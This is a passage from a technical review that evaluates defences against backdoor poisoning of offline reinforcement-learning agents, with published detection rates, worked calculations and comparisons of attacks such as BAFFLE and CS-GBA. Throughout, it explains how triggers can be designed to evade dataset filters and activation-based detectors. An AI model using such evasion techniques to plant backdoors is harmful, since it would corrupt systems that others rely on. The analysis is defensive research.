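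Using more clusters could isolate the poisoned data in its own cluster, as it did in Breakout, but it would also split the clean data more finely, and the defender would still have to identify the poisoned cluster. Inspecting each cluster's contents may help more than measuring its size. Chen and colleagues displayed each cluster of images as a mosaic and listed the main words in each cluster of reviews, which exposed the attacker's signature. For the half-cheetah, a defender could replay the states in each cluster or check how much each sensor reading varies. Any readings that the trigger fixes would barely vary in a cluster made up mostly of poisoned records.

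## How the activation methods scored on offline datasets

Gong and colleagues tested both activation methods on datasets they had poisoned with BAFFLE. On two of the four tasks, the filters did little or no better on average than deleting records at random. A few individual results were excellent, but a defender would have struggled to tell them from the failures.

### The test

The researchers used nine policies per task, one for each algorithm, all trained at 10% poisoning. They fed each policy a mix of poisoned and normal observations and saved the activations of its second-to-last layer. They ran every test five times and averaged the results.

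Activation clustering compressed each record's activations to three numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variance. It then split the records into two clusters with k-means and flagged a cluster if it held less than 35% of the total. The spectral filter was set to remove 1.2 times the true number of poisoned records, so even a perfect ranking would have a precision of only 83%.

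This version of clustering is probably weaker than the original. It uses PCA, which, unlike ICA, does not scale down large natural differences, such as those between phases of a stride. The researchers also identified the poisoned cluster by its size, although retraining had been the most reliable method in the original tests.

The table gives the published averages over the nine algorithms. Its last column is a calculation from those averages. If a fraction ε of the records was poisoned before filtering, the fraction afterwards is

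ε′ = ε(1 − ρ) / (1 − ερ/p)

where ρ is recall and p is precision. The calculation takes ε as 10%.

| Task | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Poisoning rate after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Clustering | 10.4% | 17.3% | 0.14 | 9.9% |
| Hopper | Spectral | 9.3% | 10.6% | 0.10 | 10.1% |
| Half-cheetah | Clustering | 5.1% | 12.5% | 0.06 | 11.6% |
| Half-cheetah | Spectral | 6.9% | 7.1% | 0.08 | 10.4% |
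| Walker2D | Clustering | 18.7% | 35.9% | 0.21 | 7.9% |
| Walker2D | Spectral | 19.0% | 30.5% | 0.22 | 8.3% |
| Carla-Lane (car) | Clustering | 39.4% | 49.5% | 0.42 | 5.8% |
| Carla-Lane (car) | Spectral | 23.1% | 26.7% | 0.25 | 8.3% |
| Any | Random removal of 12% | 10% | 12% | 0.11 | 10% |

Averaged over both methods, F1 was 0.12 for the hopper, 0.07 for the half-cheetah, 0.21 for Walker2D and 0.34 for the car. (Some published averages do not quite match the nine results behind them. Clustering precision on the hopper, for example, works out at 12.0%. The differences are too small to matter here.)

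### Comparison with chance

If 10% of the records are poisoned, flagging a random 12% of all records gives about 10% precision and 12% recall. Spectral filtering scored slightly below both figures on the hopper and did worse still on the half-cheetah. Clustering on the hopper flagged roughly 17% of the records and caught 17% of the poisoned ones, as random selection would.

Gong and colleagues conclude from the low precision that most poisoned observations went undetected. Recall, rather than precision, measures this, and it supports the same conclusion. Even in the best case, which was clustering on the driving data, the filter missed half of the poisoned observations on average.

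The averages also include some results far worse than chance. In 13 of the 36 combinations of task and algorithm, the spectral filter caught no poison. It always deletes as many records as its budget allows, so it must have deleted only clean ones, which would raise the poisoning rate from 10% to 11.4%. In these cases the poisoned activations probably lay close to the mean along the direction the filter used. BAFFLE's robot triggers set three velocity readings to their median values, which might pull the activations towards the mean. That can't explain the four zeros on the driving task, where the trigger is a white patch.

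The researchers do not say what share of the tested records was poisoned, so the comparison with chance assumes it was 10%. They trained the policies at a 10% poisoning rate, and four of the clustering results have a precision of exactly 10.0%, which is what clusters unrelated to the poison would give if 10% of the tested records were poisoned.

Some results do not fit the stated settings. For behaviour cloning on Walker2D, clustering had a recall of 78.9% and a precision of 10.0%. If 10% of the records were poisoned and the flagged cluster held less than 35% of all records, that recall would require a precision of at least 22.5%. Either the test contained a smaller share of poison or the researchers did not always apply the 35% rule. Recall should be 1.2 times precision in every spectral result, and in most it is, but in one Walker2D result the ratio is about five. If the true share of poison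 was below 10%, flagging records at random would have a lower expected precision, and the filters would look somewhat better against that baseline.

### The filters that worked

F1 exceeded 0.5 in nine of the 72 results (two methods, four tasks and nine algorithms). Six were from the driving task and three from Walker2D. On Walker2D, clustering reached 98.7% precision and 70.0% recall with CQL, and 36.0% precision and 100% recall with IQL. Its precision there averaged about 5% over the other seven algorithms.

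The driving results varied even more. In the table below, AWAC, BCQ, PLAS-P and TD3+BC are other offline algorithms, and the last column again assumes 10% poisoning.

| Algorithm | Return without trigger | Drop with a 20-step trigger | Clustering F1 | Spectral F1 | Poisoning rate after clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 419 | 36.1% | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0% |
| IQL | 420 | 9.1% | 0.94 | 0 | 0% |
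| TD3+BC | 49 | 32.3% | 0.92 | 0.35 | 1.0% |
| Behaviour cloning | 400 | 35.5% | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0% |
| PLAS-P | −34 | 64.2% | 0.12 | 0 | 11.8% |
| Offline soft actor-critic | −16 | 94.0% | 0.11 | 0.55 | 10.2% |
| AWAC | 31 | 48.9% | 0 | 0 | 10% or more |
| BCQ | 221 | 54.4% | 0 | 0 | 10% or more |
| BEAR | 22 | 52.7% | 0 | 0.05 | 10% or more |

Gong and colleagues suggest that the filters did better on driving because the white patch differs so much from the pixels around it. This may be part of the reason, but all nine algorithms trained on images with the same patch and clustering's scores still ranged from 0 to 1, so how each network represented the patch must have mattered too.

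On the driving data, weaker backdoors left clearer traces than stronger ones, the reverse of what one would expect. Clustering did well only on the four policies that the trigger harmed least. With IQL, it found every poisoned record even though the trigger reduced the policy's performance by only 9%. Evidently, a trigger can show up in a network's activations without changing its actions much.

Nine policies are too few to support strong conclusions. Several of them had barely learned to drive, so even a small loss in return is a large percentage drop. AWAC's 48.9% drop is about 85 points of return, while CQL's 36.1% drop is about 203.

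How well a policy has learned the task doesn't reliably predict how well clustering works on it. CQL, IQL and behaviour cloning were the three best drivers, but clustering still scored 0.92 on TD3+BC, which drove badly. The evidence is clearer on the half-cheetah, where CQL earned the highest return of the nine algorithms, 4,700, and lost 58.9% when the trigger appeared. It had learned both the task and the backdoor, but both filters scored zero on it. A defender therefore can't just use CQL, or whichever policy performs best, and trust the result.

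### Why the two methods disagree

With IQL on the driving data, clustering caught all the poison and the spectral filter caught none, although both used activations from the same layer. This can happen if the spectral filter scores records only along the direction in which the activations vary most. Suppose the activations have a variance of 100 along one direction, where the poisoned records lie near the middle. Along a second direction, the clean records have a variance of 10 and the poison raises it to 90. The filter would then use the first direction and miss the poison.

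In this invented example, the total variance is about 100 along the first direction and 90 along the second, so the spectral filter scores records along the first and misses the poison. K-means instead chooses the split that removes the most variance. Cutting a roughly bell-shaped spread down the middle removes about 60% of its variance, so a split along the first direction removes about 60. Separating the poison removes 80, so k-means isolates it. Nobody has published the variances for the IQL policy, but the example shows that one method's failure does not rule out success with the other.

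A defender could run both methods on several temporary policies and compare the flagged records. On the driving data, clustering with CQL, IQL, TD3+BC and behaviour cloning would have flagged largely the same 10,000 records, which would be a useful hint of poisoning. The defender could still train a behaviour-cloning policy on a dataset cleaned with CQL's activations.

Agreement between policies would not prove poisoning, since several policies might also all separate sharp bends from straight roads. The defender would still have to look at the flagged images. A white patch in the same corner of each would confirm poisoning, but a trigger that sets three velocity readings to their medians would be harder to notice. Gong and colleagues did not test agreement between policies, and doing so with nine algorithms would require nine extra training runs.

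### The poison that remains

The driving dataset has 100,000 transitions, so 10% poisoning alters 10,000 of them. At the average recall of 49.5%, clustering catches 4,950 of the poisoned transitions. At 39.4% precision, it deletes about 12,560 transitions in total, including about 7,610 clean ones. The remaining dataset has roughly 87,440 transitions, of which 5,050, or 5.8%, are poisoned.

No single algorithm had a poisoning rate near 5.8% after clustering. For four of the nine, clustering removed nearly all the poison, leaving a rate of at most 1%. For the other five, it had no effect or made the dataset slightly worse, leaving a rate of at least 10%.

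A residue of 5.8% could still be dangerous. *CS-GBA* planted effective backdoors at 5%, although its attacker poisons the transitions with the largest TD errors, while BAFFLE's picks them at random. When the trigger appeared on every tenth step, CQL's return on Walker2D fell from 3,430 to 452 with selected transitions, but only from 3,485 to 2,972 with random ones. When the trigger lasted for 20 consecutive steps, the returns were almost the same, at 1,791 and 1,803. So poisoning a random 5% of transitions can halve a robot's return, at least with that attack's trigger and actions.

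The poisoned records that survive a filter are the ones whose activations it could not distinguish from clean ones, so they might be better or worse than average at planting a backdoor. Gong and colleagues do not report training a new policy on the filtered data and showing it the trigger, which would test this directly. They also tested the attack only at poisoning rates of 10% to 40%, so their results do not show how strong BAFFLE's backdoor would be at 5.8%, or at the 1% left after clustering with TD3+BC.

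The published detection results also cover only poisoned datasets. Before deleting up to a third of a dataset, a defender would want to know how often the 35% rule flags clean data.

Reviewers for the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, where the paper appeared, were concerned more broadly that it lacked a comparison with state-of-the-art defences. In response, Gong and colleagues added one defence, which changes the observations a deployed policy receives instead of filtering its training data. It reduced the damage in some cases but did not remove the backdoor. For example, with the trigger present, it raised the behaviour-cloning policy's return on the hopper from 911 to 1,502, well short of the normal 3,544. The researchers acknowledged that defences they had not tried might work.

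The paper also tested Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger from a trained model. It identified none of the nine poisoned policies for either the hopper or the half-cheetah, and one of nine for each of the other two tasks. The paper attributes this to the lack of a fixed target, which means the method has no single outcome to search for.

### Later tests

Dai and colleagues tried both activation methods on trained Decision Transformer models that they had backdoored with TrojanTO. There was no poisoned dataset to clean, so the test measured whether the methods could pick out inputs carrying the trigger. It used one random seed and one target action, which had every component at its maximum.

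Activation clustering had 0% precision and 0% recall. The spectral results depended on the robot and on the threshold:

| Threshold | Hopper: recall | Hopper: false positives | Half-cheetah: recall | Half-cheetah: false positives | Walker2D: recall | Walker2D: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 8% | 100% | 37% | 1% | 32% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 5% | 100% | 15% | 0% | 12% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 4% | 100% | 3% | 0% | 4% |
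| 2.5 | 0% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| 3.0 | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the half-cheetah, a threshold of 2.0 works well. The filter catches every triggered input and wrongly flags 3% of clean ones, so precision would be 79% if 10% of inputs carried the trigger and 25% if 1% did. At 2.5, it catches none of the triggered inputs, so they must all have scored between 2.0 and 2.5, and a defender who raised the threshold that far to avoid false alarms would miss them all. Plotting the scores might help, since a tenth of the records bunched into such a narrow range could stand out. On the hopper, none of the thresholds would have caught anything.

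Dai and colleagues attribute the failure of clustering to the model's design. Decision Transformer's activations differ more between its three kinds of input (states, actions and returns still to come) than between a state with the trigger and the same state without it. If this explanation is right, a defender might do better by clustering only the state activations, but the researchers do not report trying this.

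They support their explanation with a plot in which activations from clean and backdoored models look almost identical when both models process clean trajectories. A backdoored model should behave normally on clean data, so the plot does not show whether the trigger changes the activations.

There is less evidence from other attacks. *CS-GBA* claims in its abstract that its attack evades anomaly detection, but it bases this on the design of the trigger and actions and reports no experiment on a dataset filter. *BLAST*, which does not use offline datasets, found that poisoned and clean samples had roughly the same distribution of spectral scores. Its attack delays the bad actions until after the trigger has appeared, so, unlike in BAFFLE's records, the two do not occur together.

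*Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) describes a classifier that uses activation patterns to detect a trigger while the policy is running, even when the trigger consists of rare events within the normal range of data. The classifier doesn't clean datasets, but it suggests that activations can contain evidence of a trigger that k-means or a single spectral direction would miss.

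## Triggers that match the data distribution

Outlier tests and activation filters work only if poisoned records differ from clean ones, either in the raw data or in a network's activations. An attacker can shrink that difference by building the trigger from values or events that also occur in normal data. Ashcraft and Karra (2021), in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, call a trigger *in-distribution* if the environment can produce the observation that contains it, and *simple* otherwise. In an Atari game, a greyed-out corner of the screen is a simple trigger because the game never draws one, while a ball with a particular position, speed and direction is an in-distribution trigger.

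This definition depends on whether an observation is possible, not on how often it occurs. A filter can also use frequency, so an in-distribution trigger may still be easy to find with the right statistic.

### Typical values

BAFFLE's robot triggers set three velocity readings to their medians. A range check scores these readings near zero, lower than most clean readings. If each median is close to the corresponding mean, poisoning 10% of the data barely changes the means and shrinks the standard deviations by about 5%.

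The attack changes only some of the correlations between readings. Suppose two readings have a correlation of 0.8. If the attacker overwrites one of them in 10% of records, the correlation falls to 0.76. If the attacker overwrites both in the same records, the correlation stays at 0.8, because their covariance and both variances shrink by 10%. A defender would therefore see no change in the correlations among the three altered velocities, and only a small shift in their correlations with the other fourteen readings. To recognize that shift, the defender would have to know the clean value.

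Changing one reading to a typical value can make an individual record stand out more. In the earlier example of two readings with a correlation of 0.9, a record with both readings two standard deviations above the mean had a Mahalanobis score of 4.2. If the attacker resets one reading to the mean, the score rises to 21 because the two readings no longer agree. Whether this effect would expose BAFFLE depends on how closely the robot's velocities follow its other readings, and Gong and colleagues don't report testing this.

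### Rare values in an unusual combination

The trigger in *CS-GBA* uses high readings, each around the 95th percentile of clean data. In a bell-shaped distribution, that is only 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, so a range check with a cutoff of 3 standard deviations doesn't flag it. The combination is unusual, though, because the robot's physics rarely or never makes these readings high together.

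This design hides the trigger from tests that check one reading at a time, but it should make tests that check several readings together more effective. If two readings were independent, both would exceed their 95th percentiles in one clean record in 400, and in fewer if high values of the two rarely occur together. At ε = 5%, a million-record dataset would contain 50,000 poisoned records with this combination.

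Suppose the two readings have a correlation of −0.9. A record with both at the 95th percentile then has a Mahalanobis score of 54. Estimating the mean and covariance from the poisoned data lowers the score to about 14, but if the clean data were Gaussian, fewer than one clean record in a thousand would score that high. These numbers are invented and describe a case that favours the test. In a mixed-quality dataset, the test would also flag some clean records, such as those of falls.

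### Events that occur naturally

An attacker can also choose a trigger that the environment generates by itself. Ashcraft and Karra's example is a grid world in which an agent must reach a green square without stepping in lava. The layout varies, and the trigger is any layout in which two lines of lava form a cross or a T. Their agent reached the green square in 97 of 100 episodes without the trigger and walked into the lava pattern in 94 of 100 episodes with it.

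All the sensor readings in such an observation are accurate, so checks for impossible states will not flag it. Poisoning can still change how often the pattern appears and which actions and rewards are recorded with it. Ashcraft and Karra suggest that in-distribution triggers are harder to detect, but they trained their agents online and did not test a detector.

*Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* tested an existing defence against a trigger of this kind. The defence finds the directions in which clean observations vary and removes everything else from what the agent sees. In the game Breakout, it erased a trigger that was a white square in the corner of the screen, but not one that was a missing tile in the wall, and the backdoor still worked. Tiles disappear in ordinary play, so a missing tile probably lies along directions that the defence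 keeps. However, the paper describes this gap as practically impossible under the game's mechanics, so it may be a simple trigger by Ashcraft and Karra's definition. A defender who worked out which gaps the ball can make could detect it.

In the same paper, the researchers found that neuron activations could reveal the lava-cross trigger. They recorded the normal range of each neuron's activation over 10,000 clean episodes, then flagged any episode in which too many neurons fell outside their ranges. The best version caught 92% of episodes with the trigger and wrongly flagged 3% of clean ones. If a dataset filter did as well with 1% of episodes poisoned, about 24% of the episodes it flagged would be poisoned. The researchers chose the best version by testing many settings on labelled episodes, which a defender would not have.

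*BehaviorGuard* (2026) distinguishes *instant* triggers, which appear in a single step, from *sequential* triggers, which last for several. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) used sequential triggers against simulated self-driving cars. In one attack, two other cars overtake the victim at the same time and the victim swerves left. Each moment of the manoeuvre looks like ordinary traffic, so single states give a filter little evidence of the attack. A filter that examined whole manoeuvres could still detect that a sudden left turn often follows this one.

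### A limit on tests of single records

The overlap between clean and poisoned records limits every filter that judges records one at a time. Let P be the distribution of clean records and Q the distribution of poisoned ones. The *total variation distance* between them is

TV(P, Q) = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

where A is any set of possible records and the sum runs over every possible record x. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. A filter flags some set A, so its recall is Q(A) and its false-positive rate is P(A). It follows that

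recall − false-positive rate ≤ TV(P, Q)

*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) applies this inequality to detectors of AI-written text, but it holds for any data. *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?* (2026) proves that a test reaches the limit by flagging every record that is at least as likely under one distribution as under the other. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) gives the equivalent result that the share of poison missed plus the share of clean records flagged is at least 1 − TV.

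Suppose a defender records only whether a robot's hip and knee are moving fast or slowly:

| Hip | Knee | Share of clean records | Share of poisoned records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Fast | 45% | 5% |
| Slow | Slow | 45% | 5% |
| Fast | Slow | 5% | 45% |
| Slow | Fast | 5% | 45% |

Each joint is fast half the time in both clean and poisoned records, so the distance for either joint alone is 0, and no test that uses only one joint can beat chance. For the pair, each row differs by 40 percentage points, so the distance is ½ × 4 × 0.4 = 0.8. The best test flags every record in which the joints disagree, which gives 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate. If 1% of records were poisoned, this test's precision would be only 8%.

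An activation filter is still limited by the distance between clean and poisoned records, because a trained network computes its activations from the record. It can only make an existing difference easier to detect. A filter that uses an actor's activations is limited by the distance between clean and poisoned states alone, because the actor never receives the recorded action.

If the poisoned states match the clean ones perfectly, the distance between clean and poisoned state-action pairs is the distance between their actions, averaged over states. When clean policies take the bad action 20% of the time and the poisoned records always contain it, that distance is 0.8. In a mixed-quality dataset, unskilled policies take the bad action more often, so the distance shrinks.

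Tests on groups of records can do better. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that if single records differ by a distance δ, then n independent records from one source differ by at least

1 − 2e^(−nδ²/2)

With δ = 0.1, a test on one record can beat chance by at most 10 percentage points, but for 1,000 records the distance is about 0.99. Testing many records together could help a defender who suspects everything from one contributor, but it helps less when the attacker scatters the poison. If 10% of every group is poisoned, δ falls from 0.1 to 0.01, and the test needs 100,000 records for the same certainty. It would then show that the group contains poison, but not which records are poisoned. Consecutive steps of an episode are also not independent, so 1,000 of them provide less evidence than the formula assumes.

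### Telling a backdoor from a natural feature

The limit does little to protect a trigger that is natural but rare. If an event appears in every poisoned record and in 0.1% of clean ones, the distance is at least 0.999. A defender who knew which event to look for could remove all the poison and lose only one clean record in a thousand. But clean data contains many rare events, and the defender does not know which one is the trigger.

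Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that backdoors cannot be detected without assumptions. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in an image dataset without changing the labels, so the altered pictures were still plausible and correctly labelled. The trained classifier then tended to mistake other things for cats when they had hats on. The researchers also found a trigger that nobody had planted. Adding a tennis ball to a picture could make a classifier trained on the unaltered dataset answer "tennis ball".

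Every filter must therefore assume something about the attack or the clean data. Spectral and clustering filters assume that poisoned and clean activations are separated. Other defences assume that the trigger is small, or that training on poisoned examples does not improve accuracy on clean ones. An attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They measure strength by

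s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

where g(k) is the model's average output on examples with the feature, after training on k other examples that have it. A feature is strong if one more example changes the output a lot. To illustrate this, they put a red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 images and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. They reason that if some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to single out the weaker one.

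Their filter, which uses an approximation that takes less compute, worked against a range of standard image attacks. The assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature looks riskier for robots. When a running robot's foot touches the ground, the policy should act differently, so foot contact may be a stronger feature than any trigger. A filter that deleted the records with the strongest feature could then delete the ones where the foot lands.

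On the other hand, a transition gives a defender more to check than a labelled picture does. The cat in a hat is a truthful record, while a BAFFLE record contains contradictions that dynamics and reward checks can look for without recognising the trigger. (These checks help only if the attacker edited the data after recording it.)

### Removing the separation in activations

*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) presents two attacks that violate the assumption behind spectral and clustering filters. Some training pictures with the trigger keep their correct labels, so the network has to combine the trigger with the rest of the picture. The triggers in the training pictures are also weaker and more varied than those the attacker uses after training.

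The table shows how much of the mislabelled poison each filter removed from CIFAR-10. Each attack had 150 mislabelled poisoned images. One of the new attacks blends a faint image into the picture and the other adds small patches.

| Filter | Six older attacks | New blended attack | New patch attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 54% to 98% | 13% | 10% |
| Activation clustering | 0% to 100% | 0% | 0% |
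| SPECTRE | 96% to 100% | 7% | 0% |

After SPECTRE filtering and retraining, the new backdoors still worked on 69% and 95% of test images. The silhouette scores were 0.11 and 0.09, compared with 0.26 to 0.47 for the older attacks.

Hiding the poison weakened the attack. The blended attack worked on 76.5% of images before any filtering, compared with 89.0% for the ordinary version. Adding more correctly labelled images reduced this to 56.5%. The filters also became much more effective when the attacker used 1,000 mislabelled images. The separation never vanished entirely, since a classifier given labels showing which images were poisoned could still find a difference in the activations.

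Qi and colleagues tested only image classifiers. In offline reinforcement learning, the two-batch attack in *UBA-ORL* also pairs one trigger with both good and bad actions, which might likewise make poisoned and clean activations harder to separate. But the existing filters already missed most of BAFFLE's poison, even though BAFFLE was not designed to evade them.

### Triggers that are too normal misfire

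The total variation limit also constrains the attacker. Suppose a backdoored policy behaves badly in 90% of states with the trigger and 2% of normal states. Its behaviour is then a test for the trigger with 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate, so the total variation distance between the distributions of triggered and normal states must be at least 0.88. A backdoor that works reliably and otherwise stays dormant needs a trigger that the victim policy can detect, and in principle a filter with the same inputs could detect it too. The attacks of Qi and colleagues partly avoid this constraint because they use a weaker trigger in the training data than at deployment.

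A natural event also has to be rare to make a good trigger. If it occurred independently in 0.1% of steps, 63% of normal 1,000-step episodes would contain it at least once. To keep that figure at 1%, the event could occur only about once in 100,000 steps. A million clean transitions would then contain about ten examples, while 1% poisoning would add 10,000. (An attacker has some leeway, since a robot can often recover from a single bad step.)

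A defender could look for such an excess by counting how often each combination of readings occurs. If each of the half-cheetah's 17 readings is divided into ten ranges, there are 680,000 combinations of three readings, which a computer can easily count. There are about 460 billion sequences of two such combinations, far more than the number of records, so sequential triggers are much harder to find by counting. Even for simpler triggers, the defender needs a rough idea of the normal counts, because a running robot repeats many combinations on every stride.

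Experiments on offline datasets give some evidence of misfiring. *CS-GBA* compared its trigger with a median-valued trigger like BAFFLE's, using CQL and 5% poisoning. "Trigger shown" below means the trigger appeared on every tenth step.

| Task | Normal return, median trigger | Normal return, rarer trigger | Trigger shown, median | Trigger shown, rarer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 978 | 1,941 | 32 | 33 |
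| Half-cheetah | 4,702 | 4,726 | 3,304 | 2,873 |
| Walker2D | 3,195 | 3,430 | 2,741 | 452 |

On the hopper, the median trigger halved the normal return, which would alert anyone who tested the policy. *CS-GBA* attributes this to the policy confusing ordinary states with triggered ones. That is plausible, but other changes to the attack had the same effect. With the rarer trigger, the normal return also fell to 997 when the researchers chose the bad actions differently, and to 937 when they doubled the poisoning rate. CQL may be fragile on this task. With another algorithm, BCQ, the full BAFFLE attack left the hopper's normal return at 2,157, almost the same as the 2,174 under *CS-GBA*. Counting how often the policy takes bad actions in normal states would test *CS-GBA*'s explanation directly.

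The driving experiments show misfiring more clearly. After training on the attack in which two cars overtake at once, the victim also swerved when only one car overtook. Chen and colleagues reduced the misfiring by adding recordings of similar manoeuvres with correct driving. These recordings contain no bad actions for a filter to find, though they make such manoeuvres more common in the dataset.

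Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, studied the separation mathematically, for classifiers and a trigger that shifts every poisoned input by the same amount η. If the clean data is Gaussian and the poisoning rate is fixed, a successful attack needs

‖η‖² ≥ c ln n

where n is the number of training examples and c is a constant that depends on the data. The required shift grows slowly. Going from 10,000 to a million examples raises it by about 22%. The most effective direction for the shift is the one in which clean data varies least.

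A defender also has the best chance of finding the shift along that direction. If two readings normally agree, their difference hardly varies, so a small change in it amounts to many standard deviations. The Mahalanobis distance and SPECTRE's whitening both magnify such changes. In an image experiment, Wang and colleagues found that both attacks by Qi and colleagues changed the low-variance dimensions more, relative to their normal spread, than a plain patch did.

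However, the theory does not guarantee a visible trace. If clean data does not vary at all in some direction, an arbitrarily small shift is enough. A test would then have to measure the data very precisely along that direction, and sensor noise or rounding could hide the shift. The theorems also do not cover natural events, which involve no fixed shift.

### Claims of evading detection

*CS-GBA* treats conservative algorithms such as CQL as defences and presents its results as a success against them. But CQL is conservative only about actions missing from the data, which excludes any bad action the attacker has written into the dataset. CQL also does not detect or remove suspicious records, so the fall in return on Walker2D does not show how many poisoned records a filter would catch.

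The way *CS-GBA* chooses which records to poison might even make them easier to filter out. It poisons the 5% of transitions with the largest TD errors. A defender who ranked records by TD error might examine those first, unless training on the poison had already shrunk their errors. When the researchers poisoned the next 5% instead, Walker2D's return with the trigger on every tenth step was 1,580 rather than 452. An attacker who avoided the top of the ranking would therefore do much less damage, at least in that test.

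The attack by Qiu and colleagues has no trigger, so it hides only in the sense of making small changes. The December 2025 version of their paper reports only returns, with no detection rates to support its claim of evasion. Their method chooses the size of the change to each record, ε_i, by solving

maximise Σ |δ_i| ε_i, subject to Σ ε_i² ≤ C

where δ_i is the record's TD error and C is the total budget. This is where the rule of changing each record in proportion to its TD error comes from. Suppose there are 100 records, C is 100, and every TD error is 1 except for one of 10. Equal treatment would change every record by 1. The optimal attack changes 99 records by 0.71 and the remaining one by 7.1. The total squared change is the same, so a test based on that total would do no better or worse. A test on individual records would find most of the changes harder to detect, but the largest and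 most damaging one easier.

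## Learned detectors, trusted data and repair

Most of the filters above apply a fixed rule, such as distance from the mean, and delete whatever breaks it. A defender can instead train a model to recognise damaged records, then give those records less weight or repair them. Researchers developed these methods for data damaged by sensor failures or attacks, and usually test them on noise. *Drift Q-Learning* (2026), for example, replaces 20% to 40% of the recorded actions with random ones. The papers on the three methods below (TRACER, ADG and density-ratio weighted cloning) don't test them against triggers.

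In 2024, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions*, kept every record but gave less weight to those with uncertain values. Their method, TRACER, estimates a distribution of possible returns for each recorded action instead of a single number. A more spread-out distribution has a higher entropy H, and TRACER multiplies the record's loss by

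weight = 1 / exp(H)

An increase of 1 in the entropy therefore cuts a record's weight by 63%.

The researchers corrupted 30% of the data for three simulated robots, changing states, actions, rewards and next states. TRACER's average normalised score was 24.5, compared with 18.3 for IQL and 20.3 for RIQL, an earlier version of IQL that gives less weight to records on which several value networks disagree. When they added random noise to only one of the four elements, TRACER barely beat RIQL, 61.1 to 60.0. They also repeatedly compared the average entropy of 32 corrupted records with that of 32 clean ones. The corrupted group's average tended to be higher, but comparing group averages does not show how well entropy would identify a single corrupted record.

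Xu and Chen (2025) note in *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* that even robust algorithms fail when corruption affects observations or several elements of the data at once.

### Finding and repairing damaged steps

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ADG*, repair the damaged records before training. The name is short for Ambient Diffusion-Guided Dataset Recovery, and the method uses diffusion models, the type of network behind many image generators. To train one, researchers add random noise to examples and have the network predict that noise. After k rounds of noise, a record x becomes

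x_k = √ᾱ_k · x + √(1 − ᾱ_k) · noise

where ᾱ_k falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as k rises. A trained model can then start from a noisy example and remove the noise a little at a time.

An ordinary diffusion model trained on a partly corrupted dataset soon learns to reproduce the corruption. ADG trains its first model, the detector, only at high noise levels, from k = 30 to k = 100. The added noise drowns out the original corruption, so that clean and corrupted records look much the same. If the corruption is Gaussian with standard deviation ι, the difference between the two distributions, measured by their KL divergence, is

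½ (log f + 1/f − 1) per reading, with f = 1 + ι²ᾱ / (1 − ᾱ)

This is 0 when the distributions are identical. With ι = 1, it falls from 0.10 to 0.003 as ᾱ falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

The whole procedure has seven steps:

1. Take a window of 11 steps around each step of a trajectory, with five steps on either side.
2. Train the detector on all the windows, at high noise levels only.
3. Show the detector each window at level k = 30 without adding any noise, and score the centre step by the squared size of the noise that the detector predicts there.
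4. Rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1, and flag every step that scores above 0.20.
5. Train a second diffusion model, the denoiser, at all noise levels on the unflagged steps. Where a window contains both kinds of step, ignore the errors on the flagged ones.
6. Run the denoiser on the window around each flagged step, from level 30 down to 0, and replace the centre step with the result.
7. Train any offline algorithm on the kept and repaired steps together.

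Neighbouring steps provide much of the evidence for both detection and repair. In a test on Walker2D, both were clearly worse when the models received one step at a time. Three steps on either side were enough, and longer windows made little difference.

Lowering the threshold in step 4 makes the denoiser rewrite more clean steps, while raising it leaves more corrupted steps in place. On Walker2D, a threshold of 0.20 brought the repaired data closest to the original. Liu and colleagues could measure this because they had the original data, which a defender does not have.

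If the rescaling uses the lowest and highest scores in the dataset, an attacker may also be able to hide corrupted steps by adding a single extreme record that stretches the scale. Suppose corrupted steps score up to 6 before rescaling, and the attacker adds one that scores 100. The others then fall to 0.06 or less, and the detector flags only the added step. A simple range check beforehand would prevent this.

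### How much performance repair recovered

Liu and colleagues corrupted 30% of the steps in 12 datasets. Six came from the half-cheetah, hopper and Walker2D medium-replay data, three at full size and three cut to 10%. The other six came from a robot arm in a kitchen and a robot hand. Random state corruption moved each reading by up to one standard deviation. Adversarial state corruption used changes of up to the same size, chosen to lower a trained network's value estimates.

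The table gives average normalised scores before and after repair. RDT, the sequence model described earlier, is a version of Decision Transformer for corrupted data that replaces actions it predicts poorly.

| Algorithm | Random, states only | Random, states, actions and rewards | Adversarial, states only | Adversarial, states, actions and rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 10.6 → 15.4 | 0.9 → 10.2 | 12.2 → 14.0 | 0.8 → 9.5 |
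| IQL | 24.9 → 37.4 | 19.0 → 34.0 | 32.2 → 37.9 | 33.6 → 42.0 |
| RIQL | 24.7 → 40.2 | 22.9 → 37.0 | 31.1 → 39.4 | 27.5 → 39.4 |
| Decision Transformer | 45.0 → 58.3 | 32.7 → 41.0 | 46.2 → 60.4 | 47.8 → 54.1 |
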